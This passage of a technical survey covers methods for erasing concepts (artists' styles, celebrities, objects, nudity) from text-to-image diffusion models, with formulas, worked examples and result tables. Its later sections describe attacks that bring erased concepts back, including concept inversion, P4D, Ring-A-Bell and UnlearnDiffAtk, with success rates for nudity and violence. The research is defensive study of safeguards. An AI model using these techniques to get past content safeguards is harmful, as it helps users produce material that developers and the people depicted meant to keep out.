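Participants found the unmodified model's imitations about as convincing as work by a similar human artist, which supports the artists' complaint. ESD-x removed the target style most thoroughly and affected other artists' styles least, although ratings for those styles still fell from 3.21 to 2.92. Its images in the erased style scored 1.12, far below the 3.16 for a similar human painter. A model that simply painted like someone else should have scored closer to 3.16, so ESD probably pushes its pictures away from anything resembling the artist, as the −4.3 in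 the example suggests.

ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of I2P images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Raising η to 3 and 10 increased the drop to 88% and 92%, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of everyday objects fell by 14% and 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1. ESD-u was no stronger than steering by the broader measure that also counts other inappropriate content. On the sexual prompts, it left 16% of images flagged at η = 1, against 14% for Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting and 6% for its maximum.

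Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, fine-tuning cut the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also cut recognition of the other nine objects from 78.2% to 63.2%. After churches were erased, the classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of images, because the model had learned to leave out crosses but still drew the building.

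Steering was about as effective as ESD, so the main argument for ESD was that it changed the weights themselves. The abstract of the 2023 paper claimed that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but the introduction said only that circumventing it would not be easy. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) refuted the stronger claim.

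### Giving the model something to draw instead

ESD's training target specifies what to move away from but not what should appear instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also from March 2023, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues had the developer choose an anchor concept to replace the erased one, usually a broader category. For example, "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting", and "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous from internet memes, becomes "cat".

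The software first generates 1,000 images from 200 prompts about the anchor, then makes a second version of each prompt that names the target. Writing a for the anchor prompt and c for the target prompt, the preferred loss is

loss = average of ‖e′(x, a) − e′(x, c)‖²

where x is a noisy image of the anchor. Training holds e′(x, a) fixed during each update, so only the prediction for the target moves. An extra term keeps the model drawing the anchor properly, which matters because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". If the anchor prediction in the running example is 0.5, the target prediction also ends up at 0.5, and guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. This is exactly what a request for an ordinary painting would give, whereas ESD gives −4.3.

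A second version of the loss trained the model in the usual way on mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a random cat captioned "Grumpy Cat". The model learned more slowly with this version and did no better. Kumari and colleagues also compared which weights to train. Changing only the text embedding worked for correctly spelled prompts, but the misspelling "Van Gough" still produced Van Gogh's style. Changing the cross-attention layers worked even with such misspellings. The procedure took about five minutes per concept.

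Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, approached erasure through continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Their loss has three parts:

loss = L(substitute images, target prompt) + λ Σ (Fᵢ/2)(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² + L(replayed images, their own prompts)

L is the ordinary training loss. The first term trains the model to produce substitute images, chosen by the developer, when the prompt names the target. In the second, wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ* is its original value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's output depends on that weight, so the term penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. The third trains the model on images it generated before fine-tuning.

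An alternative is to raise the training loss on images of the concept. Heng and Soh tried this to make a small model of handwritten digits forget zeros, but it kept drawing zeros while its other digits got worse. The training loss only sets a lower bound on an image's probability, so raising the loss lowers that bound without necessarily making the image less likely. Kumari and colleagues had already tried something similar on Stable Diffusion, and the model's images drifted towards noise.

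Heng and Soh used Selective Amnesia to replace Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man" and, to show that the replacement could be chosen freely, with a clown. They then generated images from 50 prompts containing his name and ran a celebrity detector on them. In images with a detectable face, the average probability that it was Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08, compared with 0.02 for ESD-x. But 35% of ESD-x's images had no detectable face, against 10% for the original model and 6% for Selective Amnesia, so ESD-x's lower score came with many images that didn't match the prompt. The trade-off was similar for nudity, where ESD's images tended to have little to do with the prompt but Selective Amnesia let more nudity through. Most of the prompts responsible named artistic styles or figures associated with nudity without mentioning it directly, so they weren't covered by the four words that Heng and Soh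 had used in training.

### Attention, salient weights and adapters

The remaining methods of 2023 differ mainly in which part of the model they change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, worked on the cross-attention maps. They fed the model noisy reference images of the concept and minimised the maps for its words:

loss = sum over cross-attention layers of ‖A_c‖²

A_c is the attention map for the concept's words. Because the attention weights at each position add up to one, attention withdrawn from those words goes to the rest of the prompt. Erasing some concepts, such as Elon Musk, took 35 updates, or about 30 seconds. Deleting a name from the model's vocabulary would take no training, but Zhang and colleagues pointed out that removing "Hillary Clinton" this way could also spoil pictures of Bill Clinton.

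Forget-Me-Not's speed seems to have made it less effective. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, tested it on the ten object classes from the ESD experiments and found that only 42.5% of its images were free of the erased object. Even that figure overstates its effect, because Stable Diffusion fails to draw a recognisable object in about 22% of cases before any erasure, judging by the ESD results. Forget-Me-Not's best score, 93.8%, was for cassette players, which the unmodified model drew recognisably only 15.6% of the time.

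SalUn begins by finding the weights that matter for the concept. It computes how sensitive the training loss on images of the concept is to each weight, then freezes the less sensitive half. The other half trains on

loss = average of ‖e′(x, c′) − e′(x, c)‖² + β · L(remaining images)

where x is a noisy image of the concept and c′ is a prompt for something else. The prediction for "church" thus moves towards the one for, say, "golf ball". When Fan and colleagues froze a random half of the weights on a small model instead, it produced noise for the erased class and worse pictures of the others. With the proper selection, 99.8% of images were free of the erased object.

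ESD scored 99.4% in the same test, but its own developers had still found the object in 12.6% of images. Churches still appeared in 1.4% of images in this test and 54.2% in the developers' test. Both groups used the same classes and nearly the same prompts, so results for a single method evidently depend heavily on who trains and tests it. SalUn's 0.4-point lead over ESD means little when results vary this much.

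Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, left the original weights alone and added a tiny adapter, called SPM, to the layers:

output = Wx + (r · x)v

Here x is the layer's input and W its original matrix. The vector r measures how much of the concept the input contains, and v is the correction to add. The two vectors amount to a LoRA of rank 1, and the adapter is about 0.05% of the model's size. Its training target is

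target = e(x, a) − η[e(x, c) − e(x, a)]

which combines an anchor with ESD's push away from the concept, and equals ESD's target if the anchor is an empty prompt. A second loss penalises any change in the model's predictions for randomly sampled text vectors, most of them far from the concept.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods by erasing Snoopy with each one and measuring how much the model's pictures of other subjects changed. The measure is the FID between images from before and after the erasure, and a lower score means less change. The last column is based on their estimates of computing time.

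| Method | Similarity to "Snoopy" (CLIP score) | Change in pictures of Mickey Mouse | Change in pictures of dogs | Processor-hours for one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| ESD | 44.5 | 129.1 | 45.9 | 0.7 |
| Concept ablation | 59.8 | 110.9 | 96.4 | 0.4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 53.6 | 75.7 | 60 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 28.4 | 10.1 | 1.2 |

ESD removed Snoopy most completely but also distorted Mickey Mouse most. SPM disturbed the other subjects far less, and its adapters also worked on popular community versions of Stable Diffusion without further training. Much of this precision comes from a step outside the weights, in which the software compares each prompt with the concept's name and scales the adapter accordingly, so a prompt about a legislator barely activates the Snoopy adapter. The comparison uses the higher of two scores, the similarity of the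 CLIP embeddings and the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt.

This gives up ESD's intended advantage, because anyone with a copy of the model can delete the adapter, as they can delete a safety checker. A developer could merge the adapter permanently into W, but only at a fixed strength, so it would no longer adjust to each prompt. SPM is therefore best suited to operators of hosted services, who may need to add or withdraw erasures as rules change.

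### Choosing the replacement

Kumari and colleagues found that their method worked equally well whether they replaced Grumpy Cat with "British shorthair cat" or with "Felidae", the cat family. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reported a broader test, which found that the choice of replacement matters. Bui, Vu and colleagues erased 25 concepts one at a time, from five groups including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and generated 500 images of each concept to check for damage to the others.

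Erasing a concept mostly damaged similar ones. Erasing the English springer, a spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected fire engines. However, images of the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) and the oboe got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts seem to be the most easily damaged.

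For each group, Bui and colleagues then tried seven replacements for the same erased concept. A synonym did the least damage but erased the least, since "waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt erased well and did similar damage to the neighbours. Close relatives that were not synonyms, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck, preserved the most.

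Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, finds such a relative automatically. Writing t for the replacement, it alternates between two players of a game:

min over weights, max over t of ‖e′(x, c) − e(x, t)‖² + λ‖e′(x, t) − e(x, t)‖²

The search picks the t that maximises the sum. The first term rules out synonyms of c, because their predictions are already close to those for c. The second favours the concepts that the erasure has changed most, which tend to be neighbours of c. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum, so that c produces t and t stays unchanged. Because t can be a blend of several vocabulary entries, the search can move gradually instead of testing every word.

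The closest relative of one fantasy painter's style is probably another fantasy painter's, so a developer who followed this advice literally when erasing a style would make the model imitate a different artist instead. A generic anchor such as "painting" avoids this but may degrade neighbouring styles.

### Whether erasing a name answers the artists

Unlike an opt-out, fine-tuning works on a model that has already trained on an artist's work. A company that runs a hosted generator can now remove a name in minutes. This would have stopped the simplest kind of imitation, in which users put the name of an artist such as Greg Rutkowski in their prompts.

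Users can also prompt for an erased style without naming the artist. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. They could erase that phrase too, but this approach requires anticipating each phrase. Gandikota and colleagues tested paraphrases by erasing one of five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then requesting the tower by name. On average, 38 of 100 images still showed the tower, down from 79 before erasure. Erasing the name and then using the descriptions gave similar results. Erasing one phrase therefore affects others too, but nearly half of the images that would have shown the tower still did. SPM is probably weaker against such descriptions, because its adapter activates less when a description shares no words with the artist's name.

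ESD-u is better at removing a style when the prompt describes it without naming the artist, because its erasure doesn't depend on the prompt. However, it also removes part of other painters' styles. The user study doesn't measure how much of an artist's style can still be produced by description, since every generated image in it came from a prompt with the artist's name.

People who imitate an artist by training a model on the artist's pictures don't need the artist's name. Kumari and colleagues acknowledged that a user with the weights could reintroduce an erased concept by fine-tuning, but they did not measure how much effort it would take. This is the more serious gap for lesser-known illustrators, because their names seldom worked as prompts and a developer has little to erase.

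## Rewriting the text connections directly, from 2023

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to remove a single concept took anywhere from half a minute to 60 processor-hours, depending on the method, and removing more concepts made the models worse. From 2023, researchers looked for ways to calculate the new weights in one step instead. They had to decide which weights to change, and two studies led by Samyadeep Basu searched for where a model stores a concept.

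### Tracing a concept through the model

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing, a technique for finding where language models store facts, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared three runs. The first was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the word vector of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer matched the prompt. In the third, they kept the noise but replaced one layer's output at every step with its output from the normal run. If the picture matched the prompt again, that layer alone carried enough information to restore the concept. They tested each layer on hundreds of captions about objects, styles, colours and actions, and scored the matches with CLIP.

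In the U-Net, many layers could restore a concept, and which ones depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could restore a concept, and only at the last token of the subject.

Basu and colleagues used this to build DiffQuickFix, an edit that recalculates one matrix in that layer so that "Van Gogh" gives the output that "painting" used to give. The edit takes less than a second. Judged by CLIP scores, it removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning. The same edit in any other self-attention layer of the encoder had no effect. After they removed 50 artists at once, the average match between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

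The edit did not work on some related prompts. "Starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, and after the researchers replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced images of the tower. An edit to the text encoder is also easy to undo in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its encoder is a public CLIP model and anyone with a copy can put the original back.

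Only some models have this single layer. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd IF, which uses a T5 encoder instead. They therefore tried another test, in which they sent "a house in the style of Van Gogh" to most of the cross-attention layers and the same prompt without the artist to a few neighbouring ones. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it.

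In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers controlled style and two others controlled objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of 70 controlled style and five others controlled objects. Five raters checked 132 pairs of images and confirmed the change in 93% of cases. The pattern was less consistent in DeepFloyd IF, where the layers that mattered for "the British monarch" differed from those that mattered for "the President of the United States".

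The two studies seem to disagree about cross-attention because they measured different things. The first tested whether one layer's output is enough to bring a concept back, and the second tested whether withholding the name from a few layers is enough to remove it. Both results make sense if the ability to draw a concept is spread across the U-Net, as ESD's developers had found with cars. In that case, editing cross-attention blocks the name but leaves much of the ability in place, a problem that later work on remaining traces studied.

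### Solving for the new matrices

Fine-tuning needs many small updates because the noise prediction depends on the weights through dozens of nonlinear layers. Each key or value matrix W, however, only multiplies a token's text vector c, which doesn't depend on the picture or the denoising step. If a developer wants the concept to give a different output v*, the error is ‖Wc − v*‖², which is quadratic in the entries of W. A formula can therefore minimize it directly, as in fitting a straight line to points, without generating any images.

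Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov used this in TIME, which they presented in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). They wanted to change a model's defaults, for example so that "a pack of roses" would give blue roses. TIME minimises the error on the edited prompt plus a penalty λ‖W − W_old‖² for moving the matrix W away from its original values W_old. The penalty applies equally in every direction, so an edit that makes doctors female may do the same to teachers. The researchers left editing many facts at once to later work.

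*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, by a group that included developers of both ESD and TIME, replaced the general penalty with a list of concepts to keep. With E for the concepts to edit and P for the concepts to keep, the method (UCE) solves

minimise Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

To erase an artist, v* is the output that the old matrix gives for "art". For nudity, it is the output for an empty prompt. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to W is zero:

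Σ_E (Wc − v*)cᵀ + Σ_P (Wc − W_old c)cᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W on one side gives

W (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ) = Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the new matrix:

W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The software applies this to the key and value matrices, which takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed concepts span all 768 dimensions of the text vectors, and each concept adds at most one. UCE therefore also keeps the 768 basis vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If these are the only kept items, each with weight λ, the formula is the same as TIME's.

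### A two-dimensional example

Suppose text vectors have two numbers and W_old is the identity matrix, so every concept initially maps to itself. The concept to erase is (1, 0), and its new output should be (0, 1).

Suppose first that the developer keeps only the basis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Writing matrices row by row, the formula gives

W = [1 0; 1 1] · [2 0; 0 1]⁻¹ = [0.5 0; 0.5 1]

The erased concept now gives (0.5, 0.5), so it is only half erased. The vector (1, 0) is listed both as a concept to change and as one to keep, and least squares averages the two targets. Lowering the weight of the basis directions to 0.1 moves the output to about (0.09, 0.91). At the original weight, the edit also moves a similar concept that was not a target, (0.6, 0.8), to (0.3, 1.1). *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in real models. After the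 style "Abstractionism" was erased, the closer another style's text vector was to it, the worse the model drew that style.

Now suppose the developer keeps (0.6, 0.8) instead of the basis directions. A two-by-two matrix can meet both conditions exactly:

W = [0 0.75; 1 0.25]

The erased concept gives (0, 1) and the neighbour stays at (0.6, 0.8). But (0, 1), which is on neither list, moves to (0.75, 0.25). This is because (0, 1) equals [(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 · (1, 0)] / 0.8, so its output must be [(0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 · (0, 1)] / 0.8. In this example (0, 1) is also the replacement concept, so a prompt for plain "art" would now give something closer to the erased artist than to art. With 768 dimensions there is far more room, but the choice of which concepts to keep still determines which others are damaged.

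### Erasing many artists with UCE

The UCE researchers took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some of them and kept the rest. They then generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions.

| Artists erased | Artists kept | Fit to the prompt (CLIP) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
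| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model still works after 100 erasures but breaks down by 500. Ordinary captions are a lenient test because few of them mention an artist. The styles of artists on neither list began to degrade once the researchers erased more than 100.

The list of kept artists shrinks as the list of erased ones grows, so the table alone doesn't separate their effects. In another experiment, the researchers erased only ten artists and varied how many they kept. They needed to keep about 500 to leave other styles almost untouched. The model with 500 erasures also kept about that many artists but still collapsed, so the number of erasures matters in itself. The smaller experiment may worry an operator more, since removing ten artists cleanly meant naming about 500 others to keep.

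UCE erased single objects better than ESD-u did, even without a list of concepts to preserve. A classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images after UCE, against 12.6% after ESD-u, and recognised the other nine objects in 79.8%, against 63.2%. Churches appeared in 8.4% of images after UCE, whereas ESD had left them in more than half. UCE was less effective against nudity, cutting the number of I2P images with nudity by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u. Like ESD-x, UCE changes only how the model responds to words.

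EMCID, a 2024 method, adds a training stage before the closed-form step and, according to Kim and Qi, can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

### MACE and the words around the name

UCE edits the last token of a concept's name. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, pointed out that the vectors for the rest of the prompt also carry information about the name, because the text encoder mixes information between words. They replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

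MACE has three stages. The first is a least-squares edit like UCE's, but applied to the words around the target. To erase "airplane", it gives the other words in the prompt the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky". It leaves "airplane" itself unchanged at this stage to avoid harming other phrases that contain it. The kept concepts come from the captions of a large photo collection, and the software has to sum them only once.

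The second stage trains a LoRA for each concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates eight pictures of the concept, segmentation software marks where the concept is in each, and training shrinks the attention that the marked region gives to the concept's name:

loss = sum over name tokens and layers of ‖A ⊙ M‖²

Here A is the attention map, M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. Most of the training uses the later denoising steps, because the early steps produce a rough outline that could be anybody. Training on the early steps to remove the actor Paul Walker would also affect Paul Wesley.

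The third stage merges the LoRAs. A weighted average works badly because, when the weights add up to one, each of 100 LoRAs acts at about a hundredth of its strength. Lu and colleagues instead solve another least-squares problem to find one matrix that maps each erased name as its own LoRA would, and maps the kept text as the original matrix did.

Lu and colleagues tested MACE on celebrities, objects, explicit content and artistic styles, with up to 100 concepts erased together, and reported that it beat earlier methods on all four tasks. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) later erased Emma Watson, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift one at a time in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. With MACE, a celebrity detector recognised the erased person in 0.1% of images, down from 68.5%, but it recognised nine other celebrities in only 34.1%, down from 62.1%. Although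 MACE was designed to spare people who share a name with the target, it seems to have made the model much worse at drawing other famous people.

MACE is also slower than a direct edit because it trains one LoRA per concept, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* says takes a lot of computation. The paper also notes that MACE relies on the denoising schedule, so it doesn't carry over to autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece.

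### RECE and SPEED

A direct edit changes what a name produces, but some other input may still give the old output. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit turned W into [0.5 0; 0.5 1]. The vector (2, −1) now gives exactly (1, 0), which is what the erased concept gave before. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same text vector feeds all 32 key and value matrices, and usually no vector restores the old output in every one of them. A vector that comes close may still be enough to bring the concept back.

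*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECE, which targets these vectors. RECE edits the matrices, derives a new text vector that still evokes the concept, erases that vector too, and repeats. A formula solves each step, so the whole procedure takes three seconds. An extra term in the search reduces the damage to unrelated concepts. Gong and colleagues reported more thorough erasure than earlier methods and better resistance to tools that search for adversarial prompts.

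UCE adds up the errors on edited and kept concepts, so a demanding edit can still change the outputs for the kept ones. *SPEED* (2025) addresses this by allowing only changes that have no effect on the kept concepts, which form a set called a null space. If the kept concept is (0.6, 0.8), the change may respond only to the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The erased concept (1, 0) has a component of 0.8 in that direction, which is enough to send it to (0, 1). The resulting matrix is the same as in the second example.

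If the developer also kept (0, 1), no perpendicular direction would remain and the matrix couldn't change. A long list of kept concepts has the same effect in 768 dimensions, so SPEED has to balance covering more concepts against leaving room for the edit. It adds slightly shifted copies of the kept concepts to cover nearby concepts, and it holds the output for the marker at the start of every prompt fixed. Its developers reported erasing 100 concepts in five seconds with less damage to other concepts than existing methods caused. *Empty SPACE* (2026) departs from UCE's objective by repeating the closed-form edit until many entries of the matrices are zero.

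### Why paraphrases got through

UCE and its successors mostly define a concept by a few short phrases that name it, such as "painting by Van Gogh". A prompt that evokes the concept in other words can have a text vector that the edit barely affects, as Basu and colleagues found with "starry night painting". *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer draws a "bear" but still draws a "grizzly" or a "polar bear". It builds a graph of related words and removes those related to the target from each prompt before generation. Like steering, this leaves the weights unchanged.

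Moon and colleagues based the edit on activations, the outputs of the cross-attention layers, instead of text vectors. An early version of their work, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, argues that text vectors describe the prompt, while activations describe what the model is about to draw. Two prompts with different words but the same subject should therefore be more alike in their activations than in their text vectors.

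They tested this by training a classifier to recognise prompts about a concept from six short phrases naming it, represented either by their text vectors or by their activations. With activations, the classifier caught about five times as many freely worded prompts about the concept. This comparison measures only recall, which is also high for a classifier that flags too many prompts.

Their method, CASE, runs the model on the six phrases with ten different starting noises and ten denoising steps each, which yields 600 activation vectors per layer. It finds the main directions of these vectors, does the same for concepts to keep, and computes

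E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

P_F is the matrix that retains only the part of a vector lying in the erased concept's directions, and P_R does the same for the kept concepts. The software then multiplies the key and value matrices by E. This requires no training, and generation takes no longer than before.

The formula leaves every kept direction unchanged, so the more a kept concept resembles the erased one, the less the edit can remove. Suppose the erased concept's activations point along (1, 0) and a kept concept's along (0.6, 0.8). E leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged but shrinks (1, 0) only to (0.36, 0), so about a third of the erased concept remains.

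The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated images from 10,000 differently worded prompts for each. The table shows the share of images in which a detector recognised the erased concept, and the average share for nine other concepts of the same kind. CURE is an earlier direct edit that removes directions taken from text vectors.

| Method | Erased artist's style | Other styles | Erased cartoon character | Other characters |
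|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 65.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 66.3% |
| UCE | 37.2% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 48.2% |
| MACE | 18.9% | 45.4% | 2.9% | 33.7% |
| CURE | 42.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| CASE | 20.7% | 60.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% |

CASE had the best combined score in every category, mainly because it did so little damage to the other concepts. It erased celebrities less thoroughly than UCE and MACE did. The celebrity detector still recognised the erased person in 10.2% of CASE's images, against 0.2% for UCE and 0.1% for MACE, and someone who wants their face gone from a model may care more about that number than about the combined score. UCE may have done poorly on styles partly because of which artists were chosen to be kept, a choice its developers had found to matter a great deal. Two of the researchers behind CASE also helped to build the benchmark.

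For nudity, CASE used 50 prompts from I2P and no list of concepts to keep. The detector found nudity in 1.6% of images, compared with 37.7% for the unmodified model and 19.6% for UCE. The model's score on harmless concepts close to nudity fell from 60.9% to 40.2% with CASE and to 57.1% with UCE.

When Moon and colleagues gave a text-based edit up to 50 natural descriptions of Pikachu, it suppressed the character better but harmed other characters more. The edit built from activations needed only a few descriptions, and adding more improved the other characters. On Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, edits built from text vectors barely suppressed the target at most of the settings the researchers tried, while edits built from activations did suppress it.

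## Adversarial prompts, and erasure trained to resist them, from 2023

ESD's developers had claimed that a concept erased from a model's weights would stay erased even if someone had access to those weights. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Minh Pham and colleagues, most of them at New York University, tested this claim. By September 2023 the study covered seven methods: ESD, concept ablation, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The researchers brought back concepts that each method had erased.

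### Concept inversion

Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who had downloaded the edited model, knew which method had edited it, and had some example images of the concept and a fairly powerful computer. They ruled out changes to the weights, because further training was an obvious way to restore a concept. Their test, concept inversion, uses textual inversion to learn a new word that makes the edited model produce the concept.

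The test is valid only if textual inversion can't teach a model something entirely new. To check, the researchers tried it on concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data probably lacked. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one of the ten digits out of the training data for one model. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse for the missing concepts. A concept that textual inversion easily recovers was therefore very probably still in the model.

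After erasure, the concept's name no longer produced the concept, but other inputs still did, as in the two-dimensional example in the previous section. Pham and colleagues suspected that all seven methods worked in effect as input filters. As evidence, they found that words learned on an edited model also produced the concept in the original model.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and over two actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

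| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, by learned word | Faces, by name | Faces, by learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
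| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

The averages hide large differences between objects. With Forget-Me-Not, the learned word brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images but churches in none. A failed search doesn't prove the concept is gone, since a better search might still find it.

For styles, 50 participants compared images with an artist's real work and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that the style was the same. Images from the edited models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used the learned word. Images made with the learned words also scored higher than those from the unmodified model, probably because the search for the words had used the artist's own pictures.

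For nudity, the researchers ran the I2P prompts through the edited models with and without a learned word. Adding the word raised the average number of exposed body parts from 26.2 to 170.9. The figure for the unmodified model was 99.8, but that model was given only the original prompts, few of which ask for nudity, so 99.8 and 170.9 are not directly comparable.

Ordinary textual inversion failed against the two steering methods, so the researchers adapted the search to each. Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting was the hardest to overcome, though it sometimes changed the whole content of a picture.

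### Tests with ordinary words

Users can't type a learned word vector into a hosted service's text box because it is a list of numbers. Three further tests, Prompting4Debugging (P4D), Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, instead searched for ordinary text that would bring a concept back. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the edited model's weights and Ring-A-Bell does not. Each test's attack success rate is based on an automatic detector. The researchers caution that an image can also count as a success by fooling the detector, and that none of the three tests checks whether the image still fits the original request.

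Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared results for several kinds of concept, using 50 to 142 prompts for each. The table shows how often a concept came back after ESD had erased it. With the unmodified model, the three tests succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

| Concept erased with ESD | Ordinary prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
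|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 4% | 26% | 12% | 36% |
| Churches | 16% | 58% | 30% | 68% |
| Nudity | 14% | 75% | 26% | 80% |
| Violence | 27% | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Illegal activity | 29% | 89% | – | 85% |

Ordinary text was therefore enough to bring back erased concepts. Ring-A-Bell was much weaker than the other two tests except on violence, so keeping the weights private probably helps somewhat, but not reliably. Styles were the easiest concepts to keep out. Yin and colleagues attributed the poor results for violence and illegal activity to the more complex meanings of those concepts.

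### Erasure as a two-level problem

The obvious reply was to run such a search during erasure and remove whatever it finds. Developers of image classifiers already did something similar, called adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on inputs altered to fool it. For erasure, it becomes a problem with two levels. The inner step looks for the input v that best brings the concept back:

v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − e′(x, v)‖²

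Here x is a picture of the concept with noise ε added, and e′ is the model being edited. A low error means that, for this model, v describes the picture well. The outer step then changes the weights to minimise

average of ‖e′(x, v*) − target‖² + β · average of ‖e′(x, r) − e(x, r)‖²

The target can be the one ESD uses, which pushes the prediction away from the concept, or the original model's prediction for an anchor such as "painting". The second term keeps the predictions for other prompts r close to those of the original model e, and β sets the strength of this term. Training repeats the two steps because each change to the weights can leave a different input that still produces the concept.

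The two-dimensional example shows what the outer step does. The first edit sent the erased concept (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), but (2, −1) still gave the old output, (1, 0). An inner step would find (2, −1). Suppose the outer step then requires both vectors to give (0, 1). Only one matrix does this:

W = [0 0; 1 1]

Because the matrix's top row is zero, no input can produce (1, 0) any more. However, the neighbouring concept (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0, 1.4), so it has lost everything it shared with the erased concept. Robust erasure in a real model has far more dimensions to work with but faces the same conflict between blocking a concept and preserving its neighbours.

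The inner step also takes a lot of computation, because the software needs a new estimate of the error every time it adjusts v, and an accurate estimate averages over many noisy pictures. Yin and colleagues compared searches that used 100 noisy pictures in total, ten pictures, and a single picture reused throughout. The searches with fewer pictures found weaker inputs for a defence to train against. On partly erased models, the images that these inputs produced matched the concept less closely, with average CLIP scores of 26.2, 25.0 and 23.8 respectively.

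Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single picture but adds a penalty when the meaning of v drifts from the concept's name. The penalty reduced the share of UnlearnDiffAtk attempts that brought nudity back from 73.9% to 12.7%. S-GRACE takes four minutes per concept. The researchers acknowledged that concept inversion still defeats it.

### Receler, RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO

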